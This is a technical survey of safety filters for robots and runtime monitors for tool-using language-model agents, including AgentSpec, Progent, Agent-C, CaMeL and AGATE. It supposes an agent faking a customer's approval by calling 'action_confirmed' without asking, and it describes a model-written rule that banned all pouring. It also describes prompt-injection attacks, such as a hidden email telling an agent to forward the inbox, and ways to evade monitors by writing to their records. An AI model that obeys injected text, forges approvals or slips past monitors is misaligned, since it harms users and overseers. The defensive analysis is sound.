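Mestres and colleagues show that when the filter enforces one barrier function, these undesired equilibria, or deadlocks, always lie on the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0. For a robot whose command is its velocity, a boundary point is a deadlock if the proposed velocity there points straight into the obstacle. With more complicated dynamics, the condition also depends on which directions the robot can push in and on how the filter weighs changes to different parts of the command. The condition does not depend on α, so changing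 α to make the filter more or less cautious does not remove any deadlocks.

They also show that for a robot in a plane, a bounded unsafe region, such as a pillar, produces 2l − 1 equilibria for some positive integer l, and that l of these are saddle points. A robot gets stuck at a saddle point only if it approaches along exactly the right line, and the slightest nudge frees it. With l = 1, the only equilibrium is a saddle point, which rarely matters in practice. With l = 2, there are three equilibria, and the one that isn't a saddle point can be stable, so that it attracts the robot from a region of starting positions. For one non-convex obstacle, they show that a stable deadlock exists whichever stabilising controller the engineer chooses.

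Adding constraints creates more places for the agent to get stuck. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) shows that equilibria can also form where the boundaries of several unsafe regions meet, such as the corner between a cupboard and a wall.

A deadlocked robot satisfies its safety condition, so the filter detects no problem. The robot may still cause harm if it is holding a hot pan or blocking an exit. Whether the planner gets a signal about the deadlock and tries another route depends on how engineers have connected it to the filter.

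One remedy is to tune the controller and the filter together. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulate a robot from many starting points and adjust both so that the robot ends near its goal. In a scene with five elliptical obstacles, the original design had three stable deadlocks and one unstable one. After training, only unstable deadlocks remained, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled starting point. With a linear controller and a single round obstacle, one unstable deadlock is the best possible result. The simulated robot was a point that can move in any direction in a plane, which is much simpler than a robot arm.

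Xue and Figueroa (2026), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, change the filter instead. They add a constraint that steers the robot along the obstacle's surface, so that it goes around when the direct path is blocked. They prove that one version has no undesired equilibria, even for concave obstacles, and they tested the method on real robots. The limit found by Chen and colleagues still holds for the standard filter, which lacks this constraint.

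Even with the equilibria removed, a robot can still deadlock by circling endlessly near an obstacle. Xue and Figueroa's method reduces this behaviour. Their proofs assume a robot small enough to treat as a point and accurate information about nearby obstacles. The proofs also do not cover the case in which no command satisfies all the constraints.

### When no command is allowed

The filter always has a solution with one barrier function and unlimited motor power, but real robots have several constraints and limited motors. Suppose the cart at 2 m/s and 1.2 metres is carrying soup that spills if it brakes harder than 1.5 m/s². The constraint protecting the person requires u ≥ 1.8 and the soup constraint requires u ≤ 1.5, so no command satisfies both. The solver reports only that the problem is infeasible.

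Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, derive a number that also gives the reason. They write each constraint k as G_k u + b_k ≥ 0, give the constraints non-negative weights λ_k that add up to one, and define

M = min over λ of [Σ λ_k b_k + max over u of Σ λ_k G_k u].

The first sum is what the constraints require, and the second is what the actuators can supply. An admissible command exists exactly when M ≥ 0. The cart's constraints are u − 1.8 ≥ 0 and 1.5 − u ≥ 0. With the worst weights, one half each, M = ½(−1.8 + 1.5) = −0.15, and stronger brakes would not help because u cancels out.

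A steeper α would help only briefly. With dh/dt ≥ −2.5h, avoiding the person requires braking at only 1.5 m/s², which is the soup's limit. But a cart that brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 1.33 metres to stop and has only 1.2, so the conflict soon returns. M describes a single instant, as Sah and Keshavan point out, so a positive value doesn't guarantee that an admissible command will exist a second later. The proper fix is to use a = 1.5 in the formula for h from the start, so that the cart starts braking while it can still stop gently.

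Sah and Keshavan mainly apply their method to groups of robots that have to avoid one another. Two robots split each constraint they have in common. In simulations with 6 to 12 robots, at least one robot had no admissible command in about half of all time steps when the shares were equal. When the method chose the shares, this fell to about 6%, close to the rate of a single filter controlling all the robots. Among robots with unequal motors, the number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. The certificate also identifies which pair of robots is causing a conflict. Relaxing that pair's constraint restored feasibility in 94% of 52 conflicts, compared with 4% to 6% for simpler rules such as relaxing the closest pair's constraint.

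Those results still leave violations in 15% of runs. Two 2026 papers provide a stronger certificate, one that covers every state the robot can reach, for restricted cases. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which checking the corners of a region of states is enough to certify all the states between them. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for robots with linear dynamics and constraints, its filter has a solution at every moment if the robot starts in a certified state.

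One of their examples is a vehicle on a line that can accelerate at up to 2 in either direction. It has five safety constraints, one of which is position + speed + 1 ≥ 0. At position 2 and speed −2.8, the left side is 0.2, so the vehicle is still safe, but the barrier condition requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, which is more than the vehicle can produce. If the vehicle accelerates at 2 instead, the left side after t seconds is 0.2 − 0.8t + t², which never falls below 0.04, and the vehicle comes to rest without breaking any of the other constraints. A filter can therefore be infeasible because α was poorly chosen, even when an accident is avoidable.

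Mousavi and colleagues repair the design by changing the α functions. The new functions exclude fast approaches like this one from the set of permitted starting states, and within the smaller set the filter always has a solution. As a result, the guarantee no longer covers some states from which the vehicle could have stayed safe. It also applies only to the linear model. They also test a filter on a detailed nonlinear simulation of an aircraft, where all three flight limits held, but the proof does not cover that simulation.

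If a conflict occurs anyway, Sah and Keshavan's method applies the command that minimizes the largest constraint violation. The cart would brake at 1.65 m/s², which spills the soup and is still too little to meet the person's safety constraint. If an engineer ranks the constraints beforehand, the filter can instead drop the soup limit and brake at 1.8 m/s² or more.

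## How can steps that are each safe add up to a violation?

A safety filter can approve every motor command in a sequence that ends with a burner on under an empty pot, because none of the motions is dangerous by itself. This is a violation by interaction, in which every step passes its own check but the sequence breaks a safety constraint.

Whether a case fits this definition depends on what information the check receives. Let v_t be that information at step t, such as the arm's position or the arguments of a tool call, and let a_t be the proposed action. The check passes or rejects each action using only the pair (v_t, a_t).

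The definition is too broad, since a check that passed everything would make every violation count as a violation by interaction. A stricter version adds that each pair must also occur in some other trace that satisfies the constraint. For example, a robot making soup correctly also turns on the burner with its arm in the same position. Any check that stops the bad trace must reject at least one of its pairs, so it also stops some harmless behaviour. Making the check stricter therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the check needs more information to distinguish the violation from harmless behaviour.

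### Six mechanisms

The simplest way for safe steps to add up to a violation is for them to happen in the wrong order. *SafeMind* includes 498 test cases in which an agent receives three or four subtasks and has to work out a safe order, such as filling the pot before turning on the stove. In software, a refund agent that pays first and checks eligibility afterwards makes the same calls as one that checks first. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking the traces of tool-using agents, takes the whole trace as input and tests whether the required calls appear in the required order, with other calls allowed in between.

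*Two conditions that are each harmless alone can cause harm when they occur together.* In *SafeMind's* example, a blender's blade spins while a hand is inside the jug. Someone may run the blender and reach in to free a piece of carrot, in either order, as long as the two don't overlap. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a software example. One update to an assistant's prompt adds Bob to a group that may use any bank account the assistant has on file. A separate update to its memory adds a particular account. Bob gains access to that account only if both updates are in place.

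*Small amounts can add up to more than a limit allows.* The refund agent's eleventh payment of 50 euros breaks a daily limit of 500. Similarly, a robot might put 3-kilogram jars on a shelf rated for 20 kilograms. Each jar is within the limit, but the seventh brings the load to 21. The robot could find the total by weighing the shelf, but the refund total can only be found from the day's payment records.

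*The agent can miss a time window.* *SafeMind* has a task in which oil must go into the pan no more than two steps after the stove comes on. Similarly, a refund agent might verify a customer's one-time code, which is valid for five minutes, then spend six minutes reading the policy and pay the refund after the code has expired.

A deadline can also pass while the agent does nothing. If the soup robot stops to wait for an instruction, a check that runs only when the robot proposes an action never runs, and the stove stays on. Such omissions are common in household tasks. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated kitchens with an average of 12 possible hazards, about seven of which remain after the task is finished, such as a stove left on or a fridge left open. Similarly, a software agent may be required to send exactly one confirmation email. A check can block a second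 email when the agent tries to send it, but it can't detect that the first is missing until the task ends.

One step can undo a condition that a later step relies on. Suppose a robot wipes the counter, puts raw chicken on it, moves the chicken to the oven, and then puts bread where the chicken was. If the check on the bread step tests only whether the robot has wiped the counter, the step passes even though raw chicken has since contaminated it. The refund agent makes the same mistake if it confirms that an order is eligible, sends a replacement lamp, and then also refunds the order based on the earlier check.

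*A step can remove every later safe option.* Suppose a robot lifts a hot tray out of the oven with both hands and pushes the door shut with its elbow. Every other heatproof surface is covered, and its grippers can hold hot metal for only two minutes. Closing the door breaks no rule, but the robot can no longer put the tray down safely. The cart that is too close to a person to stop in time also has no safe option left.

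A software agent can take steps that are each allowed and still reach a point where it must break a rule. Suppose a shop's agent must refund dangerous goods on the day a customer reports them, and may pay out at most 500 euros a day. By noon, the agent has made goodwill payments of 480 euros, all of them allowed. A customer then reports that a 60-euro heater gives off sparks. Refunding the heater that day would exceed the limit, but if a check correctly rejects the payment, the agent breaks the refund rule.

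Kim and colleagues count three things as part of safety: doing steps in the right order, meeting their preconditions, and keeping the robot in recoverable states. They note that an early error can have no effect until the robot touches a particular object much later. Attackers can also exploit these mechanisms by building a harmful task out of tool calls that each look harmless.

### Steps that undo each other

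Planning researchers met this problem in the early 1970s, when their concern was reaching the goal rather than safety. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in his 1973 MIT thesis. Block C sits on block A, and block B sits by itself on the same table. The goal is to stack A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time.

Sussman's program HACKER worked on the assumption that it could achieve subgoals one after the other in some order. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C off A to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, and then has to dismantle the stack to free A. Each subgoal has a correct plan of its own, but in both orders the second plan undoes the first. HACKER found a five-move solution, although three moves are enough.

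The short solution interleaves the two plans by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH found it by leaving steps unordered until there was a reason to order them. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) represents a plan as a partial ordering, in which some steps have a fixed order and the rest remain open. NOAH refines the plan one level at a time. After each level, small programs called critics compare the effects of every step with the preconditions of the others.

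In the block problem, the critics work as follows:

1. NOAH expands the two subgoals into "clear A, clear B, put A on B" and "clear B, clear C, put B on C".
2. A critic finds that putting A on B would cover B, which must be clear before the robot can move it. It places "put A on B" last.
3. Another critic removes the duplicate "clear B".
4. NOAH expands "clear A" into moving C somewhere else. Putting B on C would now cover a block that still has to move, so the critic schedules the move of C first.

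The conflict over C appears in the plan only when NOAH expands "clear A". A check that compares all the steps at one level can therefore pass a plan whose refinements interfere with each other, so NOAH had to run its critics again after every expansion.

*The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN* (Tate, 1983) traces all work on hierarchical planners with partially ordered plans back to NOAH. *Towards a Theory of Conflict Detection and Resolution in Nonlinear Plans* points out that such a planner must establish that *every* order the plan leaves open is correct. Ten steps with no fixed order can run in 3,628,800 ways. The paper adds that every such planner detected and resolved conflicts somehow, but that there was no coherent theory of how to do it.

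NOAH's critics could catch a safety violation only if it threatened a listed precondition, and a designer might omit conditions that matter only for safety, such as a clean counter under the bread.

### The non-compositionality theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes conditions that are harmful only together. Its model has a set V of capabilities and a list of rules by which some capabilities yield others. The rule ({u₁, u₂}, {f}) means that a system with both u₁ and u₂ also obtains f. The closure cl(A) is the set of all capabilities a system has if it starts with A and applies the rules until nothing new appears. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) contains no member of F.

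The theorem states that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof is a counterexample with three capabilities, V = {u₁, u₂, f}, of which only f is forbidden, and the single rule above:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

In the banking example, u₁ is Bob's membership of the group, u₂ is the account in memory, and f is Bob's access to the account.

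The counterexample depends on a rule with two prerequisites. If every rule had only one, any unsafe capability reachable from the combined set would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. That starting capability would belong to one of the two original sets, so that set would have been unsafe by itself.

The theorem covers less than its title suggests. Its model has no order, time or quantity, and capabilities never expire. The model therefore cannot represent an exhausted budget or a missed deadline, and an agent that can issue one refund has the same capability set as an agent that has issued eleven. The theorem shows that two components approved separately may be unsafe together. A checker can still test the combination by computing the closure of the combined set, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule list.

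Spera says the phenomenon has long been known. It occurs in systems of logical rules and in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes, and security researchers have studied for decades how someone can combine permissions to gain a higher one. Spera presents only the formalisation for AI agents and their capabilities as new. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar result in a different model, in which agents that are safe in isolation become unsafe once they can exchange messages.

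To find out how common joint prerequisites are, Spera examined 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks. In 383 of them (42.6%), at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

These figures measure how often the structure in the theorem occurs, and most instances are harmless. In Spera's travel example, a booking system can issue an itinerary only once it has both a flight and a hotel. Spera did not count how many of the 383 records involved a forbidden outcome, and says the results do not show that any safety incident happened in a deployed system. An automatic rule identified the joint prerequisites in ToolBench. Two people who labelled a tenth of the records by hand agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the rule could still over- or undercount. Spera planned to repeat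 the study on two more benchmarks, with independent labels.

### Testing for interaction

Zhang and colleagues measured actual violations in agents that improve themselves by updating their memory, prompts, skills and tools. The updates came from published self-improvement methods, with no attacker involved. To separate violations caused by interactions between updates from ordinary failures, the researchers ran the agent with neither update in a pair, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the first three runs were safe and neither update made the agent less useful. They repeated this with groups of three updates, requiring all seven smaller combinations to be safe.

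| Benchmark | Pairs safe separately | Unsafe together | Triples with every smaller combination safe | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | not tested | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

A tester who had tried every update alone and in pairs would have approved all 18 unsafe triples. The rates are weak evidence about deployed agents because they differ by a factor of ten between benchmarks, 11 pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, and all the tests used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model from 2025. The updates are also lasting changes to an agent rather than steps in one plan, although the same logic applies to both.

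Without controls that separate the two, repeated errors can easily be mistaken for interaction between steps. Farag and colleagues asked nine language models to judge single household actions and then to write whole plans, which averaged about 22 steps. The best model at judging actions was right 92.6% of the time. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 78.2% of its tasks safely, and the others stayed below 65%.

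Long plans are harder to make safe, but the result does not show that safe steps combined into unsafe plans. The benchmark's simulator tests each action against the current state of the kitchen, so many failed plans contain an unsafe step. Repeated chances to fail could by themselves cause a drop of this size. A planner that handles each hazard correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, avoids all 12 in a kitchen only 78% of the time (0.98^12).

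### What the state has to record

A check on one action at a time can still enforce a rule about a whole sequence if the state it receives contains the right facts. Let h be a history that has not yet broken the constraint, and σ(h) the state that the check receives after h. The check can judge every next action correctly exactly when, for all such histories h and h′ and every action a:

if σ(h) = σ(h′), then h followed by a breaks the constraint if and only if h′ followed by a does.

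If this condition fails, some action is allowed after one history and forbidden after another, but the check receives the same state both times. It therefore returns the same verdict in both cases and is wrong in one of them. If the condition holds, each combination of state and action has one correct verdict, which the check can look up.

A robot might be required to fill a pot before heating it but have no way to measure the water level. Its state records only that the pot is on the stove and the burner is off.

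| History | State without a record | Remembered bit "pot filled" | Correct verdict on "turn on burner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| place pot | pot on stove, burner off | 0 | reject |
| fill pot, place pot | pot on stove, burner off | 1 | allow |

A check cannot distinguish the two histories using only the current state, but it can with one stored bit. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the robot fills the pot, and the check allows heating only if the bit is 1. With the bit included in the state, the rule about order becomes a condition on the current state and action.

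The other mechanisms need different records. A running total needs a number. For conditions that are harmful together, the same check has to receive both facts. A time window needs a start time and a timer that can trigger the check when the agent is idle. For steps that undo each other, later actions must be able to reset the record. For example, putting raw chicken on the counter has to set "counter clean" back to 0, and draining the pot has to reset "pot filled".

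Even with a complete record, a check can allow a step that removes every later safe option. The robot with the hot tray may have an accurate list of covered surfaces and still close the oven door, because closing the door breaks no rule. To prevent this, the check must also test whether the robot can still continue safely after each step.

*ToolGate* (2026), a system that attaches a contract to each tool, shows how single-step checks can add up to a guarantee. It defines a trajectory as safe when every step in it is safe. This seems to contradict Spera's theorem, but the two results rest on different assumptions. *ToolGate* keeps a shared state, and its proof assumes that the contracts are sound and that an invariant holds at the start. Each permitted step then preserves the invariant, so by induction it holds after any number of steps.

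For the shop's limit, the invariant is paid ≤ 500, where *paid* is the day's total refunds in euros. The contract for `issue_refund` allows a call only if paid + amount ≤ 500, and adds the amount to *paid* afterwards. After ten refunds of 50 euros, *paid* is 500 and the contract rejects the eleventh. If the state doesn't include *paid*, no contract can check it, and the induction can't show that the limit holds.

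### The cost of keeping records

The records for 20 ordering rules take only 20 bits, and the system can run 20 small checks on each call. Analysing the rules in advance is harder, because 20 bits have 2^20, or about a million, possible settings. An engineer who wants to prove that the agent can never reach a point where obeying one rule means breaking another may have to consider many of these settings.

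Some rules need a separate record for each object. The refund agent has to track eligibility for each order, since finding that a lamp can be refunded doesn't show that a kettle can. The records also have to be in one place. If the shop runs five copies of the agent, each with its own counter, together they can pay out 2,500 euros a day without any counter exceeding 500.

Engineers also cannot write a record for an interaction they have not identified. Zhang and colleagues calculate how quickly the number of combinations to test grows. With three types of component and n stored items of each type, there are 3n² + n³ combinations of two or three items, each of a different type. For n = 10 that is 1,300, and one new item adds another 120. For n = 20 the total is 9,200. They propose checking only the combinations that the agent activates in the current run.

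In Spera's model, engineers can instead list the minimal unsafe sets, those that become safe if any one member is removed. A combination is then safe if it contains none of the sets on the list. Under the paper's definitions, engineers can quickly test whether a given set belongs on the list by computing its closure, then recomputing the closure with each member left out in turn. This conflicts with Spera's statement that the test is coNP-complete, which would probably make it infeasible for large systems. The harder problem is that the list can be exponentially long.

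### What each level can detect

The table shows which mechanisms a check at each level can detect. The last column assumes the check receives the current state and one proposed action but keeps no record.

| Mechanism | Abstract plan | Subgoals | Single action, no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | yes, if the plan names both steps | yes, if the earlier subgoal leaves a fact to test | no |
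| Harmful together | only if the plan mentions both conditions | if both are present at a checkpoint | yes, if the state includes both |
| Running total | only if the plan includes the amounts | if something measures or counts the total | only if the total can be measured |
| Missed time window | rarely, because steps have no fixed length | late, at the next checkpoint | only if the state shows when the window opened |
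| Undone step | yes, if the plan lists the effects | yes, by testing the fact again | only if the fact can be measured |
| No safe option left | if the check covers the rest of the plan | if the check tests what is still reachable | no |

A check on the whole plan covers all the named steps at once, so it can compare their order without keeping a record. But it usually lacks durations and exact amounts.

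A check on single actions runs during execution and receives current values, such as the actual amount of a refund or the temperature of a pan. But "turn on burner" and "issue refund" are the same actions whether or not the required step came first. To enforce the order, the check has to keep a record of earlier steps, as the systems in *AgentLTL* and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* do for tool calls.

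Checks on subgoals can supply part of that record. When the robot finishes cleaning the counter, the system can test the result and store it as a fact for later actions to use. But the fact can stop being true before the next checkpoint. IS-Bench (Lu et al.) avoids relying on checkpoints alone by tying conditions to risky actions.

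## How much must a check on single actions remember, and how far must it look ahead?

A check that keeps no record can stop a tool call that is dangerous in itself, such as a payment to a stranger or a command that deletes system files. Many guards for language-model agents work mainly this way. They are fast and easy to understand, and they are enough for some hazards.

### Judging each call alone

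*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule for a household robot triggers when the robot is about to pour something. It checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't. A rule can also respond by asking the user, having the language model reconsider, or running a different action.

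Suppose someone tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Finding, filling and carrying the mug are harmless. Only the pouring is dangerous, and the rule can detect it from the action and its target alone. This rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases in the test. Without rules, the robot carried out 79% of the hazardous instructions in the worst category. With 12 hand-written rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any category, but the share of safe instructions it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

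Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows that the language can express such hazards, not that an engineer would foresee new ones. When they had OpenAI's o1 write the rules, one rule banned all pouring, even onto houseplants, and another did not forbid putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies rules to a tool's name and arguments, and blocks every call that no rule allows. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule for Slack messages to that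 recipient. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the agent obeys, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it.

An attacker might also manipulate the model that revises the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that decides logical questions, to compare each new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval, so the agent's permissions can't grow unnoticed.

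Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the result reflects the quality of the model's rules without the protection that approval adds. The initial rules alone, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring one of several acceptable products.

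Both systems have some memory. Progent's current policy reflects what the agent has learned so far, and a condition in AgentSpec can be code that reads earlier steps. But Progent's rules have no counter, so a rule that allows refunds of up to 50 euros allows any number of them, unless the model happens to narrow the policy in time. In AgentSpec, a developer who wants a rule that depends on earlier steps has to write the code to track them.

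### Checking a call against the whole trace

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, which makes history part of the rule language. It keeps a trace of every tool call with its arguments, its output and the relevant facts from the tools' databases. The central rule has the form Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂), which means:

for every time t at which the agent calls P and φ₁ holds, there is an earlier time t′ < t at which it called Q and φ₂ held.

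The rule After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) is the same with t′ > t.

For a retail agent, P might be the tool that reads an order and Q the tool that looks up a customer. The condition φ₂ requires that the lookup succeeded and that the customer it returned owns the order. This is stricter than a check that stores only one bit for "customer identified", which would let an identified customer read someone else's order.

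Agent-C checks each call before it runs:

1. The language model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C queries the tools' databases for any facts that the rules mention. These queries change nothing.
3. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
4. A solver looks for some way of continuing the trace that satisfies every rule. If one exists, the call runs. If not, the model has to generate a new call.

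With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete only the rejected call and let the model continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts their models again from the beginning. After a set number of failures, it records an error message that the model receives on its next turn.

The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays a shop or airline customer and the agent must follow the company's written policy. They added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. Over all 199 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 77.4% and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C, both obeyed them in 100%. The table gives the figures behind these averages. "Utility" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

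| | Rules obeyed without Agent-C, ordinary tasks | Rules obeyed without Agent-C, manipulative customer | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The 100% follows from the design, since a call that breaks a rule never runs. The rise in utility is more informative, because a stricter guard could easily have left more tasks unfinished. Part of the rise comes from counting a task as a failure if the agent completes it by breaking a rule. Agent-C therefore raises the score whenever it turns such a run into a compliant one. The gain for Claude on airline tasks, 1.5 percentage points, is barely larger than the reported margin of error.

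Checking the trace also takes time. An ordinary task took Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without it. The same model obeyed the rules in 37.7% of ordinary shop tasks without a guard and in 84.1% with AgentSpec. Agent-C's developers wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and a more elaborate set might have done better.

Conformance here means obeying the rules as written. An agent can reach 100% conformance while doing harm that no rule mentions, or while satisfying a rule through a false record. For example, some of the benchmark's policies require the customer's confirmation before a change. The researchers represented this with an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to add the customer's approval to the trace. If the agent calls it without having asked the customer, the trace contains an approval that nobody gave.

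### When the trace lacks the facts a rule needs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how well rules about earlier events in a run work on recorded traces. They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a setting. They replayed AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, through MonPoly, an established program for monitoring such rules.

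The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 runs that contained no attack (29.3%), which is far too many for a guard that blocks calls automatically.

The high rate of false alarms comes from the recordings. The rule for payments is

pay(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time.

In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start of the run, and so never approves a proposed action. A rule that allows payments only after approval therefore flags every payment, whether the user or an attacker requested it. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work consists largely of payments, the five rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, and a list of forbidden words in tool names would have flagged the same runs.

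The recordings also have no timestamps, so a monitor can establish the order of two calls but not the time between them. This rules out conditions such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to demonstrate such a rule, and MonPoly passed a data export 12 hours after consent but flagged the same export at 48 hours.

Both gaps can be closed. In τ-bench, where the customer keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain an explicit approval before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the researchers could not use it to measure how many attacks the rules would catch with approvals present.

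History did help where AgentDojo's traces contained enough of it. One refined rule flags a transfer only if the payee never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every payment, it lowered false alarms in the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the refined rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

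All of these figures count alarms on recordings. None of the detections came later than the final harmful call, so a guard that checks calls before they run could have acted on every one in time. The recordings don't show what the agent would have done next.

A rule about history can also fail if an adversary can write to the record it reads, because a planted message can make a stranger look like a known payee. Kekatos and colleagues dealt with this by counting a payee as known only if the details came back in answer to a lookup that the agent had made. Against the attacks they tried, this restored the original detection rate without adding false alarms. It would not help against someone who controls the database itself.

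Approvals need the same treatment. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts an approval only as an event from the program that runs the agent, never as a statement in text the model has read or written. Each approval covers one tool with exact arguments, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. Approvals also expire after a set time and permit a limited number of uses. These rules close the loophole left by a tool like `action_confirmed`.

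### Remembering where a value came from

A record of past calls doesn't show whether an email's text contains a secret the agent read ten steps earlier. To determine that, the system has to label the data.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known system of this kind. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, CaMeL uses two language models. The first writes a plan for the user's request as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The second extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot call tools or send instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

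Suppose the refund agent has read a customer's record, which includes an internal note that the customer is on a watchlist. The note is labelled as readable only by staff. If the agent drafts a reply using the note and the order date, the reply inherits the note's stricter label, and the policy blocks sending it to the customer. A check on the message alone would have to recognise the secret from the wording, which is hard if the agent has paraphrased it.

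Labels also protect against manipulated arguments. An instruction hidden in a document can't change CaMeL's plan, but it might still change the email address that the second model extracts from it. The address's label records the document as its source, so the policy can refuse to send private data there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with sandboxing, which restricts what a program may access. A sandbox that allows email also allows a plausible email full of private data. The same paper warns that Python's exceptions and loose typing prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

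Sources differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks with comparable task performance, whereas Shi and colleagues list an effect on utility among its drawbacks. The design is likely to cause some failures on tasks whose steps aren't all clear from the user's request. With the to-do list in Alice's email, for example, the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list, but in CaMeL the model that writes the plan never reads the email.

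AGATE tracks where data came from without replacing the agent's design. It stores fingerprints of short fragments of everything the agent reads and looks for matches in outgoing calls. Its memory is limited, so new fingerprints from each source eventually replace older ones, and a slow enough leak could continue after the matching fingerprints are gone. Because AGATE matches on wording, a rewritten value got past the check in one test, and 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios triggered refusals.

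### What the past alone can enforce

The verdict of each of these checks depends on what has happened so far and the call now proposed. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it when necessary. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result as saying that a monitor can enforce only policies that are safety properties of single runs. In this technical sense, a policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a first moment after which no continuation can comply with the policy. The monitor can then stop the program just before that moment.

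The refund limit of 500 euros a day is a safety property, because once an eleventh payment of 50 euros breaks it, no later action can undo the violation. Every Before rule in Agent-C is also a safety property. "Send a confirmation after every refund" isn't one, because the agent can still send the email after the refund has gone out. Stopping the agent at that point would prevent the email, so Agent-C has to let the refund through. If the agent then tries to finish without sending the email, Agent-C ends the run with an error that reports the omission, but the email remains unsent.

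Adding a deadline changes the rule but doesn't solve the problem. "Send a confirmation within five minutes" fails at a definite moment, but the failure is caused by time passing, which no monitor can block.

A monitor that can delay or insert actions can enforce more than one that can only stop the agent. It could hold back the refund until the agent has written the email and then release both, or send a standard email itself. AgentSpec's rules can insert an action like this, but someone has to decide in advance which action to insert.

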